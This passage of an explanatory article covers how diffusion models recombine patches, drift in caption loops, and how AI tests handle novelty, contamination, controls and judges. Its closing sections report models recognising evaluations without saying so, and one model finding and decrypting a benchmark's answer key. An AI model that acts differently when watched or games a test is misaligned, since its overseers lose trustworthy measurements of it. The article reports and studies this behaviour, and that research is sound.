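The sum runs over every training picture x. The weight W(x) is the probability that the current noisy picture came from x, so the weights add up to 1. Each training picture pulls the noisy picture towards itself, and the closest one pulls hardest. As the noisy picture moves closer to that training picture, the training picture's weight increases until it outweighs all the others and the result is an exact copy of it.

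Real models fall short of this ideal, and Kamb and Ganguli traced the models' originality to two restrictions in convolutional networks, which many image models use. Such a network changes each point based only on a small area around it. It also applies the same procedure everywhere, so it treats identical patches the same way wherever they appear. With these restrictions, the weights no longer depend on the whole picture. The network pulls each small area separately towards the training patch it most resembles, which can come from any position in any picture.

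If the training set contained only two pictures, one all black and one all white, a perfect model could produce only those two. A model that processes one small patch at a time would turn each point black or white according to which colour is more common nearby. Different areas can settle on different colours, so the result might be a black area on a white background, which is in neither training picture. Every patch away from the boundary between the colours would still exactly match a patch from one of the training pictures.

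Kamb and Ganguli turned this account into a formula that needs no training and used it to predict the images that trained networks would generate from the same starting noise. For small networks trained on handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces, the predictions closely matched the networks' images, with a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. A later physics paper, *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026), starts from this account and aims for a simpler description that depends on only a few properties of the training data.

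The account also explains extra limbs. In the late steps, the network processes very small areas of the image. A patch at the edge of a body can develop into a sleeve or a leg because either would be normal there, and the area is too small to show how many limbs the figure already has.

These networks were tiny and took no prompts, so the theory doesn't cover how words affect a picture. Large generators also use attention, which connects distant parts of a picture and should help with counting. When Kamb and Ganguli added attention to their networks, the match fell to about 0.77 for everyday objects, and the pictures the networks produced contained more coherent objects than the predicted ones. A patchwork therefore only partly explains how modern systems work, but it suggests why a generator can put a familiar texture on an unfamiliar object more easily than it can give an animal an exact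 number of legs.

### Loops that end in generic scenes

Small losses of unusual detail can add up. In 2025, researchers connected an image generator to a program that describes pictures, and used each description as the prompt for the next picture. Over many rounds, the pictures converged on a few kinds of generic scene.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose an unusual detail has an 80% chance of surviving each round, in which the caption has to mention it and the generator has to draw it. Its chance of surviving ten rounds is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Once a seven-legged spider has been drawn with eight legs, the next caption gives the generator no reason to draw seven. Ordinary details also disappear, but the generator tends to add them back without being prompted. The loop therefore gradually replaces unusual details with common ones, even if each picture matches its caption fairly well.

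People rarely run such a loop on purpose, but something similar could happen when someone asks a chatbot to describe a picture and has another program redraw it from the description. Keeping the original prompt in every round would prevent most of the drift.

### A picture instead of an admission

A diffusion model produces a picture on every run, even when the prompt is impossible, much as a classifier assigns a category even when it has no useful signal. It can't reply that it doesn't know, as a language model can, so any statement that the request failed has to come from a language model working alongside it.

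Image generators do occasionally acknowledge their mistakes. Gemini acknowledged that its spider still had eight legs, which Keleher considered a large step forward. Davis obtained a fuller admission in July 2025 after asking ChatGPT for a coffee cup with many holes. It drew a full cup that should have been leaking. When Davis objected a second time, ChatGPT agreed that the cup could not hold coffee and offered to draw one with decorative holes and a solid inner lining. Davis accepted, but the new picture looked much like the first and showed no lining. ChatGPT could describe the problem and a sensible solution in words, but neither affected the drawing.

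A system that inspects its own picture may still misread it, because models that read pictures can also substitute something familiar for what the picture shows. In Wang and colleagues' study, a model shown a peacock with three legs answered that it had two. Qwen3-VL 32B correctly judged the position of one object relative to another in 83.2% of ordinary pictures but only 41.2% of pictures with unusual arrangements. So a generator that draws the spider with eight legs could be paired with a checker that would count eight however many were drawn.

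Sixteen solved examples of ordinary and unusual pictures raised the largest Qwen3-VL model's accuracy on unusual pictures by 27.2 points and hardly changed its accuracy on ordinary ones. The model could evidently already read the unusual pictures, and the examples made it use that ability. A model that checks images generated from strange prompts would probably work better if it were given a few such examples and not told what the picture is supposed to show.

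## How tests of unusual inputs are designed and what they can show

A model's response to a strange input shows how the model handles novelty only if the input was not in its training data. The novelty must also have caused the response, rather than something else such as an ambiguous word, and the model must respond similarly on a second try and outside a test.

### Finding material a model has not seen

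| Material | Why it should be new | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | It appeared after the model's training data ended | Later models may have trained on it |
| Unpublished | It has never been online | There is little of it, and outsiders can't easily check the results |
| Generated | A program creates each item, often at random | It can be artificial, with patterns that a model can learn |
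| Privately held | The testers keep the items secret | Outsiders have to trust the testers |

One example of new test material is a US mathematics olympiad that opened on 21 March 2026, after the training data of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ended. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) reports that the model scored 96.7, compared with 69.3 for its predecessor. Opus 4.8 could not have memorised these problems, but olympiad problems resemble one another, so the score is evidence of how well it solves new problems of a familiar kind.

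*Critical Confabulation* uses unpublished texts. The researchers removed an event from the timeline of a person's life and asked models to fill it in. Some of the models were from the fully open OLMo 2 family, which the researchers could check for contamination.

Turner (2026) reports in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public, and asked a model how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. As in the *Doctor Fry* test, secrecy keeps the questions usable but makes the results hard for outsiders to check.

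Testers can also use both public and private questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which developers can try out a public set but have only restricted access to a private one. If the two sets are equally hard and a model does much better on the public one, it was probably trained on the public questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) proposes publishing test data in a form that models can't learn from but that still works for testing.

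### How test items get into training data

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of test items as contamination, even without an exact copy. These can reach a model through blog posts and teaching materials, and may remain in the training data after a developer deletes exact copies.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reported unusually direct evidence of contamination in base models, which have had no post-training as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved questions followed by a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to write other questions from the same test, with their answers. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question and the reference answer.

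By this standard, ERNIE leaked 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and reproduced a typo, "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9.1%. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, ERNIE leaked 85.4% and the DeepSeek model leaked none.

The researchers then rescored the models, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last among four models. DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. The adjusted score can understate ability, because a model might have solved a memorised problem without having seen it. ERNIE leaked 158 of the 164 HumanEval problems, so its adjusted score there could not exceed 3.7%. But the matching rule misses paraphrases, so a model with no detected leaks may still have seen the test.

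The evidence about models with post-training is less direct. One task asked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, it included vocal ranges that a hidden test checks but the task never mentions. The model may have partly guessed these, since textbooks give typical ranges for the four voices. However, while solving 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden requirements on nine, and its predecessor did so on one.

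The model's score also fell from 83.8% on 89 familiar coding tasks to 68.0% on altered versions. Memorisation could explain the drop, but the altered tasks may also have been harder.

### When a test becomes famous

In October 2024, the programmer Simon Willison announced a test for language models, the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG file describes a picture in text, as a list of shapes and coordinates, so a language model can write one. By 2026, Willison's blog had 161 posts tagged with the test, and a pelican on a bicycle had appeared in a Google keynote. The prompt is no longer rare, so a good drawing could now come from general skill or from training on drawings of pelicans riding bicycles.

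A bad drawing is informative even if the model has seen the test before, because having seen it should have been an advantage. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, noted that even the best models' pelicans still looked "laughably awful". He also argued that he would catch a company that trained for the test by trying other animals on other vehicles.

In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) combined eight animals with six vehicles and had seven models draw each of the 48 combinations three times, for a total of 1,008 pictures. Another model rated the animal, the vehicle and the action in each picture from 1 to 5.

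The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations, but it may be harder to draw than a cat on a skateboard. Castillo therefore estimated how much better each model drew it than expected from that model's other pictures. Suppose a model usually scores 0.2 points above the average model, but its pelican on a bicycle scores 0.9 points above the average for that combination. The extra 0.7 points would suggest special training.

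The largest boost he found was 0.35 points, for GLM-5.2, which was small enough to be chance. He tested 21 effects (seven models' results for pelicans, for bicycles and for the combination), and only one passed the usual 5% significance threshold, about as many as chance alone would produce (21 × 0.05 = 1.05).

The margins of error averaged about 0.6 points, so the study could have missed a modest boost. Because the method compares each model with the average of the seven, it would miss a boost that all of them shared. It also could not detect a company that had trained its model on drawings of animals on vehicles in general. Willison, who calls his own test "deeply unscientific", praised the study as much more thorough than his spot checks.

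In April 2026, a reader suggested combining such tests in one prompt, and Willison (2026) published the result. The prompt asked for a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. ChatGPT Images 2.0 drew all four in the right order and added an unrequested road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". Because it is an image generator, its success can't be compared with language models' attempts to write SVG files.

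The stacked prompt will also become less useful if people discuss it enough. A large set of combinations stays useful longer. Adding eight possible riders to Castillo's grid would give 384 prompts, and a tester could pick a few at random for each new model.

### A sound twin for every strange question

Castillo's other 47 prompts were controls. Tests that use nonsense questions need controls too, because a model that objects to every question would otherwise get a perfect score. The best control is a sound question that is similar to the nonsense question in wording, length and subject.

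Suppose a tester writes 100 nonsense questions and a sound twin for each. Model A flags 90 of the nonsense questions as senseless, but also 60 of the sound ones. Model B flags 70 and 5. Balanced accuracy, which Lee also used, takes both groups into account:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of nonsense questions flagged + share of sound questions not flagged)

| Model | Nonsense flagged | Sound questions flagged | Balanced accuracy |
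|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | ½ × (0.90 + 0.40) = 0.65 |
| B | 70 of 100 | 5 of 100 | ½ × (0.70 + 0.95) = 0.825 |

A test with only the nonsense questions would rank A first, although B is much better at telling the two kinds apart.

Balanced accuracy treats missing a nonsense question and wrongly flagging a sound one as equally serious, but one may be worse than the other. A misses 10 nonsense questions and wrongly flags 60 sound ones, while B misses 30 and wrongly flags 5. If a miss is w times as bad as a wrong flag, A is better only when 10w + 60 is less than 30w + 5, which means w must be above 2.75.

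Nonsense is also much rarer in ordinary use than in the test. If 100 of 10,000 questions are nonsense, A will flag 90 of them and 5,940 sound questions, so only about 1.5% of the questions it flags will be nonsense. B will flag 70 nonsense questions and 495 sound ones, so the share will be about 12%.

A control can be faulty. Castillo meant "plane" as an aircraft, but models often drew the animal standing on a flat surface, and the program that listed each picture's contents found no vehicle in 25 of 168 cases. If he had compared bicycles only with planes, this ambiguity could have made the bicycle drawings look suspiciously good. Designing a closely matched control can take a lot of care, as Bae's grounded twins show.

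### Different failures behind the same accuracy

Two models can have the same accuracy even if one declines the questions it can't answer and the other makes up answers. *The Character of Confabulation*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, tries to separate such failures using a distinction from clinical psychology. In 1987, Michael Kopelman described two kinds of false account given by patients with memory disorders. Spontaneous confabulations are confident and elaborate, while provoked ones are brief wrong answers to direct questions.

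The researchers measured three features of a model's answers:

- **Confidence of delivery**, from the entropy of the model's token probabilities. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely.
- **Elaboration**, from how much supporting detail the answer contains.
- **Self-monitoring**, from the gap between the confidence the model reports and its actual confidence.

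They used these measurements to sort 200 answers to general-knowledge questions into six categories. The answers came from a small DeepSeek reasoning model (1.5 billion parameters), run with its reasoning switched on or off.

With reasoning off, the model got 3% of the questions right and declined 69%. With reasoning on, it got 17% right and never declined, but 66% of its answers were fabrications (29% spontaneous and 37% provoked). Reasoning raised accuracy, but it would lower the model's score if each right answer added a point and each wrong answer subtracted one. Per 100 questions, the model would score at best 17 − 66 = −49 with reasoning on and at worst 3 − 28 = −25 with reasoning off.

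To check the categories, the researchers labelled 50 answers by hand and calculated kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their agreement score was 0.71, which corresponds to agreement on about 80% of the answers if chance alone would produce 30%. That is fairly good, but the study tested only one very small model, so it is better evidence that accuracy can hide such a change than that the change is common. The clinical terms describe the answers and don't imply that the model has anything like a memory disorder.

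*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) divides errors by cause instead of style. It uses "confabulation" for an error that persists however one changes the prompt or settings, which suggests that the model lacks the knowledge. In a "semantic illusion", the model has the knowledge but still answers wrongly. People make the same kind of mistake when they are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark and answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. A tester can show that an error is an illusion by finding a wording that produces the right answer, but it is much harder to show that no such wording exists.

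### Judges, repeats and wording

Many tests use language models as judges, and two judges can agree often without being reliable. If each approves a random 90% of replies, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The 80% agreement among BullshitBench's judges is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often each judge gave each grade.

Averaging results can hide why models disagree. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. On a set of realistic office tasks, GPT-5.4 gave more weight to the realistic work, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often treated explicit signs of a test as decisive.

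The wording of the question mattered even more. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 about the likely motivation behind transcripts from two sets of tests, it labelled at most 5% of them as tests, but when they asked about the transcripts' origin, it labelled more than 89% of the same transcripts as tests. A study using only one of these questions would have produced a clear but misleading result.

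A single sample, or even a few samples, can mislead. A model that fails 20% of the time has a 51% chance (0.8³) of completing three attempts without a failure.

A tester should set the wording, the number of attempts and the reasoning setting in advance, then report them. Fortune (2026) reports that AI companies are known to re-run tests under different conditions to raise their scores. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra gave "barely any details" about one hallucination test, not even the number of questions.

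### Models that recognise a test

A model may infer from an unusual prompt that it is being tested. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment, especially when the scenario was unusual. Anthropic responded that its scenarios needed to be more realistic.

Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use when asked directly. Each score was the chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. Because the questions themselves raised the possibility of a test, the scores measure only this ability and not whether models suspect a test unprompted.

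Models can also recognise tests without being asked. Developers describe this in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 recognised tests at significant rates and did not always say so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists such recognition among the limits on what the company's alignment tests can show. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that system cards measure recognition in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare. In that paper's own experiment, the internal activity of all six models distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones.

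A model that mentions less often that it is being tested may still recognise the test. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned it less often than an earlier model did, and Forkast reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research warned this could mean the model was either less aware of the test or just less open about it.

It is uncertain how much a model's answers change when it recognises that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they write that they are being tested. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

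In at least one clear case, a model acted on its suspicion that it was being tested. According to samsen-knowledge's *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*, the model became suspicious partly because a question was so specific and obscure. It then worked out which benchmark the question came from, and found and decrypted the answers. Such cases were very rare among the benchmark's 1,266 problems.

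If a model recognizes that nonsense questions are a test, that could affect its result in either direction. It might check more carefully for a trick, or it might treat the question as a quiz and give the kind of answer a quiz expects. An odd request can also have an innocent explanation. A small Qwen model responded to the pelican prompt by suggesting that the user "might be a kid playing with words".

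To find out whether a model answers differently when it recognizes a test, a tester could ask each question both by itself and in the middle of a long, realistic conversation. A question about the effect of invoice fonts on earnings looks much less like a test after an hour's work on a company's accounts. If the model objects to the question only when it is asked by itself, the score from that version overstates how well the model would do in real use.

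### What one striking example can establish

A single genuine and clearly wrong answer from a model proves that the failure can happen. One invented quotation is enough to refute a claim that the model never invents them, or to warn someone who was about to rely on it for quotations.

A single failure posted online doesn't show how often a model fails, because people share the examples that surprise them. If 50,000 people each try one odd prompt on a model that fails once in 1,000 attempts, about 50 will have a failure to post, and the other 49,950 answers will attract little attention. Collections of difficult cases have a similar bias. OpenAI warns that results from its hardest safety tests are not estimates of how often problems occur in normal use.

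A run of good answers is limited evidence of reliability. A model that fails on 3% of questions still has about a 5% chance of answering 100 questions without a failure (0.97¹⁰⁰).

One example also rarely reveals the cause of a mistake. A chatbot that recommends walking to the car wash may not have considered that the car has to be there, or may have considered it and given the short distance more weight. More screenshots of the original question can't show which happened. They also can't reveal the opposite mistake, which Li, Zhang and colleagues found by asking about matched errands.
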